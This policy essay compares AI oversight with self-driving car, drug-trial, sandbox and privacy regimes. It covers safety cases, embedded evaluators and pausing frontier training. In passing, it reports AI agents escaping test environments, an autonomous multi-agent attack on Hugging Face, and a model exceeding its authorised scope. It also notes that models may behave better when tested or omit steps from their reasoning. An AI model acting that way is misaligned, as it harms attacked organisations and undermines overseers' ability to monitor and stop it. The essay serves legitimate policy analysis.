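The number of escapes a company reports also depends on how closely it monitors its agents. Suppose two developers each have 80 escapes a year, but one monitors every run and reports all 80, while the other monitors a tenth of its runs and reports eight. A reader who compared the totals would trust the careless developer more, and a regulator who punished high totals would give the careful one a reason to monitor less. Figueroa and colleagues found the same weakness in fines that depend on proof of harm. Mandatory reporting would help only if it included common definitions, the total number of runs and some check on how well each company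 monitors them.

Public databases of AI incidents have the same gaps. The OECD runs one that collects cases from the news. Its entry *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), dated 20 July, has an AI-written summary of an attack by an autonomous agent. OpenAI disclosed its involvement only the next day, so a count of incidents by developer on 20 July would not have attributed the attack to OpenAI. The Medicare case could not have appeared in any database of public reports while only OpenAI knew about it. These databases are useful for finding examples and kinds of harm, but their totals may rise because there is more misuse, or because more people use AI or more journalists cover it.

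The missing comparison is an even more serious problem for chatbots and suicide. Worldwide, about nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in spring 2025 resembled the world's population, about 45,000 of them would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised the rate by 1 per cent, it would cause 450 extra deaths that nobody could identify from the total. If it instead lowered the rate by 1 per cent, by comforting people or persuading them to seek help, court records would not show the 450 lives saved.

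The lawsuits cannot show whether chatbots increase suicide overall. A court can examine one death closely because the conversations survive and it can order the company to produce them. To measure the overall effect, researchers would need data on users and otherwise similar non-users, or a trial in which some users received a stronger safeguard before others. The companies hold most of the records needed for such a study.

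METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of agents' misbehaviour. According to The Decoder, investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. Investigators can then explain why an incident happened and whether a remedy deals with its cause, which they cannot do from brief database entries, however many there are.

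### Consent

The novices in Hong and colleagues' biology trial had agreed to take part, but Hugging Face's staff, the Australian government and Suzanne Adams had no such choice. ChatGPT's users are in between, because they chose the product but could agree only to the risks they knew about. Many benefit from it. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask it about health and wellness every week. But users cannot take into account a fault that the developer has not yet discovered. Even when the developer knows about a fault, a 15-year-old is poorly placed to judge the risk.

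People outside the laboratory cannot each consent to a risk that reaches anyone with a computer, because developers could not ask them all and one refusal would stop every experiment. The practical alternative is for the public to decide through its government how much risk to allow. Surveys give some idea of what people want.

For *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project asked American adults to choose between safety rules and faster AI development. Eighty per cent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while only 9 per cent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. This is strong evidence against the idea that the public has tacitly accepted greater risk in exchange for speed. But the question left out how much slower development would be and what people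 would lose by it. Someone who supports data security rules might still object to a two-year delay in a new medical treatment.

Pew Research Center (2025) found in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* that 58 per cent of American adults worried more that government regulation would not go far enough, while 21 per cent worried more that it would go too far. Experts had similar worries about weak regulation but expected much more from the technology. Fifty-six per cent of them thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Experts may know more about the benefits, but they are also more likely to receive them, so their willingness to take a risk cannot replace the consent of people who expect to gain less.

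Both surveys predate the agent incidents of 2026 and cover only Americans. Australians whose records may be at risk have no vote on how California or Washington regulates OpenAI.

Even a clear majority would not settle what a developer owes the people it harms. Voters accept road traffic although they know it will kill some people who never agreed to the risk. In return, most countries require drivers to carry insurance and stop after an accident. Hugging Face did not learn who had attacked it until five days after its public disclosure, and the Australian government did not hear that anything had happened for 12 weeks.

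## Comparisons: self-driving cars, drug trials, sandboxes and privacy law

Other technologies have comparison data that AI mostly lacks. Governments record miles driven and road deaths, and drug companies test new medicines against a placebo or an older treatment. Economists have measured what happened to financial start-ups after a regulator let them test products under supervision, and to mobile apps after a stricter privacy law took effect. These results are useful for AI only where the same conditions hold for AI models.

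### How slowly use proves a car safe

A driverless car that has never killed anyone may simply not have driven far enough. Suppose it causes a death with probability r in each mile, whatever happened in the miles before. Its chance of covering n miles without a death is then (1 − r)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below r, a tester must keep driving until a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance at that rate. With ln as the natural logarithm, this gives:

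n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − r) ≈ 3 ÷ r

In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated that driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no deadlier. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death during those miles would raise the requirement to about 435 million.

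More ambitious claims need far more driving. The table gives the miles required at 95 per cent confidence. In the last row, the test also has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

| Claim about the cars | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, after a clean record | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
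| 20 per cent better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they depend on the human death rate being fixed and exactly known. The rate had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, so a car that was safer than human drivers might lose that advantage within a decade.

Advocates of early release can use this arithmetic to argue for a larger fleet. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) pointed out that 10,000 cars would cover the 275 million miles in six weeks, and called widespread deployment "the true test". But everyone sharing the road with those cars would be part of the test. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies as an intermediate step, along with simulation and rules that regulators plan from the start to revise. Under such rules, a board reviews the pilot's evidence on a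 fixed date, and the regulator then changes the safety requirements.

Ruling out a bad self-driving car before release takes far less testing than certifying a good one. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a closed track at the University of Michigan. The system had only 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also revealed previously unknown dangerous situations. A few thousand miles are enough to reject a system that crashes this often.

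The formula also applies to AI models. Three million conversations without a particular failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it happens less than once in a million conversations. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in spring 2025 held just one conversation a week, OpenAI would have collected that many in about an hour. Chatbot developers therefore have plenty of trials but too few ways to notice a failure. The police learn of a fatal car crash, while bad medical advice from a chatbot may leave no trace outside the conversation.

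The trials must also be independent and involve the same system. A developer that replaces its model has to start counting again, unless it can show that the new model fails in the same way. Agents working together may not fail independently. In the attack on Hugging Face, about 700 of them failed together, so thousands of earlier runs by isolated agents would have been poor evidence about the risk. There is also no accepted human rate for most of what a frontier model does, so a regulator would first have to decide what r should be.

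### The case for releasing imperfect cars

If proof takes so long, waiting for it may itself kill people. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Kalra and David Groves that puts a figure on this loss. They compared two ways of introducing driverless cars in the United States:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
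| Safety when they go on sale | 10 per cent better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Nearly perfect by | 2035 | 2040 |
| Time until they cover 80 per cent of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions. Releasing self-driving cars early saved more lives in the long term in all of them, and in the near term in most.

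The first cars contribute very little to that total. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. Cars 10 per cent safer than human drivers would have prevented about 185 of those deaths if they had covered 5 per cent of miles. Cars 90 per cent safer that covered 80 per cent of miles would have prevented over 26,000. Early release saves lives mainly because the slow process of replacing old cars and improving new ones starts sooner. Learning on the road accounts for only part of the benefit. In the two scenarios above, that learning brings near-perfect cars forward by five years, while the strict rule keeps all driverless cars from consumers for 20 years.

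The strongest assumption is that the first cars are already safer than human drivers. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing a 10 per cent improvement in the death rate would take about 51 billion miles of driving, so no regulator could confirm that a car was that much safer before allowing it on the road. RAND acknowledges that there is no accepted method for measuring this. If the cars were 10 per cent worse than human drivers, early release would at first kill more people, and the case for it would depend entirely on how fast the cars improved.

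Kalra also warns that one bad crash could turn the public against the technology and stop the industry, which might lead to the greatest loss of life. She therefore puts the right moment to deploy the cars between when they are slightly better than the average driver and when they are nearly perfect. Her husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving company, when she did this research. RAND disclosed this and says he had no influence on the report, which went through peer review.

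The argument fits an AI product that would replace something people already do badly and that causes a known number of deaths. A tool that reads scans slightly better than tired doctors could be an example. The argument fits a new frontier model much less well, because the model does not simply take over an existing activity with a known death toll. The worst outcome also differs. A faulty car can kill the people near it, and a software fault could repeat that harm across a fleet, but the car cannot copy itself onto other companies' computers.

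### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever the computer was driving, and the employee who was supposed to watch the road was looking at her phone.

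Uber's cars had driven about 3 million miles by then. Cars as safe as the average American driver would have had only about a 3 per cent chance of causing a death over that distance, so one death was fairly strong evidence that something was wrong. Driving that far without a death, however, would have been almost no evidence that the cars were safe. Uber could have discovered most of these faults without a death. As with OpenAI's monitoring before the attack on Hugging Face, a check of the safety arrangements would have shown that they depended on one person staying alert during a boring task.

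Arizona suspended Uber's tests, and Uber settled with some of Herzberg's relatives. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the employee, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

That October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise disputed that it had kept the dragging from state officials, but in 2024 it admitted giving federal authorities a false report that left it out. General Motors stopped funding the taxis a month later.

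A permit that officials could suspend thus cost Cruise its driverless service within weeks, while the lawsuits over chatbots have moved much more slowly.

Waymo has the best record of the three companies. It began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers, compares 56.7 million miles without a human driver with human driving in the same places and on the same types of road, in the same types of vehicle. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95 per cent interval, 87 to 99). They did not do significantly worse than people in any of the 11 types of crash. Crashes with suspected serious injuries were 85 per cent rarer,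 according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

Waymo has an interest in this result, but outsiders have reached a similar one. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, published a study in July 2026, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read each report of a driverless crash and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same areas. Its rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven much less, it was 4 per cent higher. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites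 another study, based on insurance claims, that also found substantial reductions.

The comparison has flaws in both directions. During the IIHS study, Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways, where people have 22 per cent of their police-reported crashes, and they often travelled empty, which left fewer people to injure, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted. But people fail to report about half of their crashes, so the human crash rate is probably too low. A good deal of error would not eliminate an advantage of 68 per cent.

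The effect on deaths remains uncertain. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's record had passed 220 million miles by March, with 94 per cent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury. Those miles were all on urban roads that Waymo had mapped beforehand. Even if nobody had died in them, the 3/r rule would give an upper limit of about 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the 2013 average for all drivers. Bringing that limit down to the average would take 275 million miles without a death, a distance Waymo could reach fairly soon, since it now drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, measuring a 20 per cent reduction in the death rate would take over 50 years.

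Waymo's experimentation has clearly worked, but it was cautious. The company spent 11 years on the technology before it offered the public a driverless ride, and then expanded city by city. Cruise also expanded in stages and under permits, so expanding in stages did not by itself guarantee safety. Three companies are too few to show which difference mattered most.

Self-driving car trials show that outsiders need to know how much a system was used, as well as how often it failed. IIHS counted 50 crashes involving Cruise that people would probably have reported to the police, but it could not calculate Cruise's crash rate because American rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. Only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control also lacks a measure of use, so it can't be converted into a rate.

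### Drug trials

Drug regulation is precautionary, because a company may not sell a new medicine until it has shown that the medicine works and is acceptably safe. But the company shows this by experimenting on people. After tests on animals, a phase 1 trial gives the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 usually involves up to a few hundred patients and phase 3 up to a few thousand. Doctors continue to report side effects after approval.

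The volunteers must consent after learning the known risks, and an ethics board must approve the plan. In many large trials, an independent committee also reviews the results while the trial is running. It can recommend stopping early, usually under rules the researchers set beforehand, if the drug is harming people, has no realistic chance of helping them, or works so well that withholding it from the comparison group would be wrong.

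Experiments are safer when they expose few subjects at first, as a London drug trial showed in March 2006. Researchers gave six healthy men an experimental antibody, TGN1412, about ten minutes apart. All six suffered organ failure, though they survived. The dose was one five-hundredth of what monkeys had tolerated, so animal tests had failed to predict the harm to people. If the researchers had waited a day after treating the first man, they would have injured one person instead of six. An expert group appointed by the British government later recommended leaving an interval between the first volunteers. An AI developer can apply the same rule to agents by starting one and reading its full record before starting a thousand.

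Trials before approval still miss rare harms. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the 3/r rule shows only that the reaction probably affects fewer than one person in 1,000. Trials can also miss an increase in a common illness. Merck began selling its painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004, after millions of people had taken it and a trial had shown that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Researchers found the danger because the trial compared Vioxx with a placebo. A doctor could not tell from a single patient whether the drug was to blame, because so many people have heart attacks anyway. Judges in the chatbot cases face a similar difficulty with suicide.

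The standard of proof need not be the same for every drug. American regulators conventionally accept a 2.5 per cent chance that a useless drug will pass its trial. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates the threshold that would do the least expected harm to patients, counting the harm from approving useless drugs and from rejecting useful ones. These two harms are the error costs in Kaivanto's rule, and the paper estimates them from American data on the burden of each disease. For pancreatic cancer, which usually kills and had no good treatment, Montazerhodjat and Lo's 2015 working version put the best threshold at 27.9 per cent. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best threshold was stricter than 2.5 per cent.

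To see what the looser threshold does, take a trial large enough to recognise 80 per cent of useful drugs at the conventional standard, and change only the standard:

| | 2.5 per cent threshold | 27.9 per cent threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Useless drugs approved, per 1,000 tested | 25 | 279 |
| Useful drugs rejected, per 1,000 tested | 200 | About 13 |

A patient with pancreatic cancer may reasonably prefer the looser approval threshold, since someone with no alternative loses little by taking a drug that does not work. But if only one candidate drug in ten were useful, about 72 per cent of the drugs approved at that threshold would be useless, compared with 22 per cent at the conventional one.

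AI regulators could likewise vary the burden of proof by use, requiring less evidence for a model that helps doctors treat a fatal disease than for a companion chatbot that is slightly more entertaining than existing ones. But the calculation depends on the same patients gaining from a correct approval and losing from a wrong one. When a company releases a model that criminals can use to attack hospitals, the gains and losses fall on different people.

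Two further differences make drug trials a weaker guide to frontier models. The drug tested in phase 3 is the same one that patients later take, while a developer may retrain its model between the test and the release, or a few weeks after release. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better, which a drug cannot do. Consent and small first steps transfer well to AI, but certificates that stay valid for years do not.

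### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tests a product on real customers under the supervision of a regulator, which relaxes or adapts its rules for the test. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first in 2016, and more than fifty countries have followed. The aim is to learn from real use, as in the experimentation-first approach, while the regulator keeps the power to limit harm.

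The best evidence on the British scheme is about funding. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that firms entered in successive groups to estimate the effect of entry. Firms raised 15 per cent more capital after they entered, and their probability of raising any increased by 50 per cent. They were also more likely to survive and took out more patents.

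These results are good for a start-up and its investors, but they do not show whether customers were safer, whether the regulator discovered a danger it would otherwise have missed, or whether any firm changed a product because of what the supervisors saw. The Bank for International Settlements noted in its summary of the research that governments set up sandboxes partly to stay alert to emerging risks. The amount of capital raised does not measure whether they succeed. Until customers began to lose money, a sandbox in which the regulator approved everything might attract as much investment as one in which it caught every fault.

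AI sandboxes are too new for a study of this kind. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires every member state to set up at least one, alone or jointly with others. A firm that follows the agreed plan in good faith is exempt from fines under the act but still liable for damage to others, and the authority can suspend a test if it finds a serious risk that cannot be reduced. Spain started early with a pilot for high-risk systems and used the experience to write practical guides for other firms. The guides may help companies comply, but they are not evidence of how much harm the supervision prevented.

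In the United States, Utah created an AI office in 2024 that can agree with a firm to ease particular state rules for a limited time. One of its early subjects was mental health chatbots, and in 2025 the state passed a law on them that, among other things, restricts the sale of users' data. This is a modest example of a sandbox leading to a rule. Utah later agreed to let the company Doctronic use its AI to renew certain prescriptions, with doctors reviewing the first 250 in each class of medicine. By the 3/r rule, 250 renewals without a serious error would show that such errors probably occur less than 1.2 per cent of the time. That might be an acceptable start for a skin cream, but it would be a poor reason to stop checking renewals of a drug whose helpful dose is close to a harmful one.

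Texas has set up a sandbox that lets firms test AI systems for up to 36 months without some of the licences they would normally need. In October 2025, the British government proposed an AI Growth Lab, which would let regulators temporarily change individual rules for supervised tests in fields such as health care and housebuilding. They would not be able to change some protections, including consumer and workers' rights. The proposal was a plan published for comment, so it shows what ministers wanted but not what such a lab would achieve.

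Sandboxes suit narrow products in fields that already have strict rules. Doctronic had a reason to accept Utah's supervision because a machine could not otherwise have legally renewed a prescription. In most places a developer of general-purpose models needs no permission to release one, so relaxed rules give it little reason to enter a sandbox. A sandbox for frontier models would have to be compulsory or offer something else that developers want. It would also need to publish results that financial sandboxes do not, such as the faults supervisors found, the products they stopped, and the harm to customers per thousand uses.

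### What a privacy law cost app makers

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, suggests what harm a broad precautionary law can do alongside its benefits. It strengthened people's rights over their personal data, for instance by requiring app makers to ask permission before using the data to target advertisements. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracks 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. After the GDPR took effect, about a third of the available apps left the store, and the number of new ones fell by half in the following quarters. ITIF (2022), a technology-policy think tank, quotes the fall as 47.2 per cent.

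Janßen and colleagues then modeled which apps people want and when developers find it worthwhile to make them. They estimated that the law reduced consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay for them, by about a third in the long run.

A loss that large is possible because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. Suppose one new app in 1,000 becomes a favourite. If the number of new apps falls from 100,000 to 50,000 and nobody can predict which will succeed, users lose 50 of 100 favourites. If developers could predict this, they would abandon only the failures, and users would hardly notice. The learning argument for permissionless innovation is a serious one, and this is a form of it that economists can measure. No one complains about the loss because most of it consists of products that nobody ever saw.

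The Oxford computer scientists Kollnig and Binns (2022), however, objected in *Response* that a preprint of the study had no control group and left out an important variable. They thought it had probably overestimated the number of apps the law drove out, and that other changes in the store might explain the departures better. Without a similar group of apps that the law did not affect, a researcher cannot separate the effect of the GDPR from the effects of anything else that happened in the same months. The objection is strongest for the apps that left, but the figure for new apps also relies on a before-and-after comparison, so it deserves some of the same caution.

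The study also puts no value on the privacy that the law was meant to protect. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary by the American research bureau that issued the paper, reports that European apps became less intrusive. Janßen and colleagues wrote that the costs were substantial "whatever the privacy benefits", so their figure of a third reflects only the law's costs. The disappearance of an app that copied its users' address books without asking could count as a loss, even for people in those address books who had never heard of the app.

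Critics of AI regulation can fairly use the study as a warning about rules that apply to everyone. The GDPR raised costs and reduced advertising revenue for app makers, many of whom already earned very little. A law that put similar duties on every small firm building products on top of an AI model could drive out many of those firms, and some good products would be lost. A test that applied only to the few companies training frontier models would affect far fewer businesses, and those businesses have far more money. Its main drawback would be delaying a handful of powerful products, and the effect of that delay can't be estimated from a count of missing apps.

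## Experimenting under supervision: staged access, outside evaluators and power to stop

A developer or a government can attach conditions to an experiment without forbidding it. Companies, legislators and researchers proposed or tried many such conditions in 2026, including embedded evaluators and safety cases. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing access, like an employee's, to a developer's work. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

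| Arrangement | What the developer can still learn | Who can stop the work | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Whatever existing models can show | The developer | The developer, and customers who wait |
| Staged access | How a limited group fares with the model | The developer | The developer, and people without access |
| Embedded evaluators | Everything, with outsiders watching | The developer | The developer and the evaluators' funders |
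| Safety case | What earlier models show, then more once a judge accepts the case | Whoever judges the case | The developer |
| Mandatory testing | Everything up to the point of approval | A regulator | The developer and taxpayers |
| Wait before a model helps build its successor | Everything except how well the model does that research | A regulator, if a law requires the wait | The developer |
| Building government capacity first | Everything | Nobody at first | Taxpayers |

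### Companies that stopped themselves

OpenAI paused training twice in the late summer of 2026. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning for its products for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In September, after further misbehaviour by its agents, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Reuters then cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

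OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the most encouraging of these, because the company acted on its own tests before any customer had the model. In 2025 it had overruled its testers' doubts about a GPT-4o update and withdrawn it only after the public had used it. OpenAI gave up only the GPT-6.1 Astra release, though, and continued the line of research. On 1 December, AISI published results for a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

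Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that more than 100 employees are due to join the dozens who have already moved to safety and security work. The security fixes support the premise that people use a delay to learn, but the number of issues does not measure how serious they were. The fixes also concern security, and a company can make its model much harder to steal without learning whether the model pursues the goals its developers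 intended.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models and put off the full internal deployment of one model, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Both decisions still allow a limited group to use a model. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model suggests that such a group can find serious faults.

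Anthropic's shareholders bear part of any loss from the delay. The company had listed on Nasdaq earlier in November at $83 a share, and on the morning of Amodei's announcement the price rose by about 8 per cent to $98.85. Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise gives no sign that investors thought the delay would be ruinous.

Voluntary stops are weak because a company can change its mind about when to make them. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company with a long lead loses the least by pausing, so the new policy allows Anthropic to stop when it would lose little and to continue when the race is close. If two rivals followed this policy and neither had a significant lead, each could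 continue while waiting for one, even if both would prefer to stop together.

The delay in November shows that Anthropic can still pause without a pledge. But without the pledge, outsiders can no longer hold the company to a commitment to pause.

### Safety cases

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. OpenAI, the company that did most to defend learning by release, proposed in September 2026 that developers should have to make a safety case before frontier training continues. Altman and Brockman's statement of 30 November would likewise require a developer to demonstrate that its safeguards are sufficient before it goes beyond a capability threshold. This is close to the strong form of the precautionary principle, but applied only to a few steps by a few companies.

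Engineers have long used safety cases. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The operator, who knows the platform best, must list the hazards and explain why each is under control, so that a critic can challenge a particular step in the argument.

A safety case for testing AI agents might make three claims:

1. The agents cannot leave their test environment.
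2. If they do leave, a monitor will raise an alarm.
3. After an alarm, staff will stop the test before the agents do serious damage.

An assessor would then ask for evidence of each claim. OpenAI could not have supplied that evidence before the attack on Hugging Face, because it had missed warnings and left out monitoring. Writing the case would have been a very small burden compared with the attack.

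A bad safety case can give false comfort. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that its safety case was based on the assumption that the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and missed the hazard that destroyed it. An AI developer with many harmless releases behind it could easily make the same mistake, particularly if its next model behaves differently.

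Altman and Brockman want shared standards and accept that applying them will require some judgement, but they do not say who should judge the case. If each developer judges its own argument, the requirement produces useful documentation but gives no one new power to stop the developer. If rivals judge it, they have a commercial reason to reject it. A regulator would avoid both problems but would need staff who understand frontier models well enough to find the weak step in the argument.

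### How to tell that a model has crossed a threshold

A capability threshold requires a measure of capability. In Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist proposes perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the words (or pieces of words) that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

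A model that always gives the correct word a one-in-ten probability has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Better predictors have lower perplexity. Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large amount of text, and that other training methods mostly make use of that intelligence. OpenAI has published its own results, although he acknowledges that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

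Altman and Brockman call perplexity an approximation and would use it alongside other evaluations. The result depends on the text used, since a model that has already read the test passages will predict them too well. It also depends on how the model divides text into pieces, because shorter pieces are usually easier to predict. A regulator would have to choose the text, keep it secret and put every developer's figures on a common scale.

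A more serious problem is that perplexity describes a model as it is right after pretraining. Reinforcement learning can later teach the model to reason for longer or use tools, and several of the most dangerous abilities of 2026 depended on these skills. Two models with equal perplexity could therefore differ greatly in their ability to attack a computer network.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among others. He quotes a commentator, whom he identifies with METR, who doubts that it is exactly right for pacing but prefers it to a computation threshold. Much of developers' progress now comes from using computing power more efficiently, so a limit on computation would miss a growing part of it. This is a fair argument for using perplexity as an early warning, but it does not show that a regulator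 could safely permit everything above one figure and forbid everything below it.

For the first threshold, OpenAI would make permission depend on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. This is sensible, because a developer that cannot monitor a model cannot rely on most of its other safeguards. But monitorability is hard to test, since models may leave important steps out of their written reasoning. According to NDTV Profit, Altman adds that the limits could rise as confidence in safety grows and people's own abilities expand. He calls the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

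### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR access like an employee's. Anthropic wants evaluators who are expert in frontier models, own no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially. They would see confidential evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions, which should narrow the gap between what the company and outsiders know.

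Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and safety practices. It can demand narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing what they cover.

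Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit working on biological risks, started in that tier by reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

The first test of the arrangement came three weeks later, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep information from other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might have disagreed.

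Readers at least know that the evidence is missing, because METR had secured the right to disclose this. A company's own report would not include such a warning. But a legal speed limit would have to control the speed of AI-assisted research, so a government would need access to the redacted evidence, not just the published version, to set one.

Mowshowitz calls the original promise excellent but concludes that it has not fully held up in practice. Even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to protect, which makes full access expensive and annoying for them. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more open as talks went on.

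Karpf doubts that the arrangement can work without a law. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but Karpf points out that those supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the AI evaluators. If Anthropic paid them what it pays its own staff, they would depend on the company. If they earned a fifth as much as the employees beside them, many would eventually apply for a job there. He fears a repeat of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

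The objection applies more to the arrangement than to METR's conduct so far. METR's investigators took no payment from OpenAI for the July inquiry, and METR made the Anthropic redactions public. However, Anthropic chose METR and can choose another evaluator. An evaluator that finds a serious danger can publish a warning but cannot stop a training run, and it risks losing access if it embarrasses the company too often. A regulator that paid evaluators from a common levy and assigned them to companies would remove much of this pressure.

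### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei asked Congress to make such arrangements compulsory. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and InfoCom describe the proposal, which has five parts:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents and give sensitive details to evaluators or regulators.
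2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** The law would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. One possible rule is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help to improve future frontier models.
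5. **Pacing.** The government could block training or use when a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed much less in June. It compared frontier models to aircraft and called for independent tests before release, with a government power to block or reverse the release of models that failed, but not to stop training. It also explained that Anthropic had supported only transparency laws before 2026 because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and detailed rules might have missed them. His position has since moved from disclosure about products to control over experiments, which come earlier in the sequence from laboratory to public.

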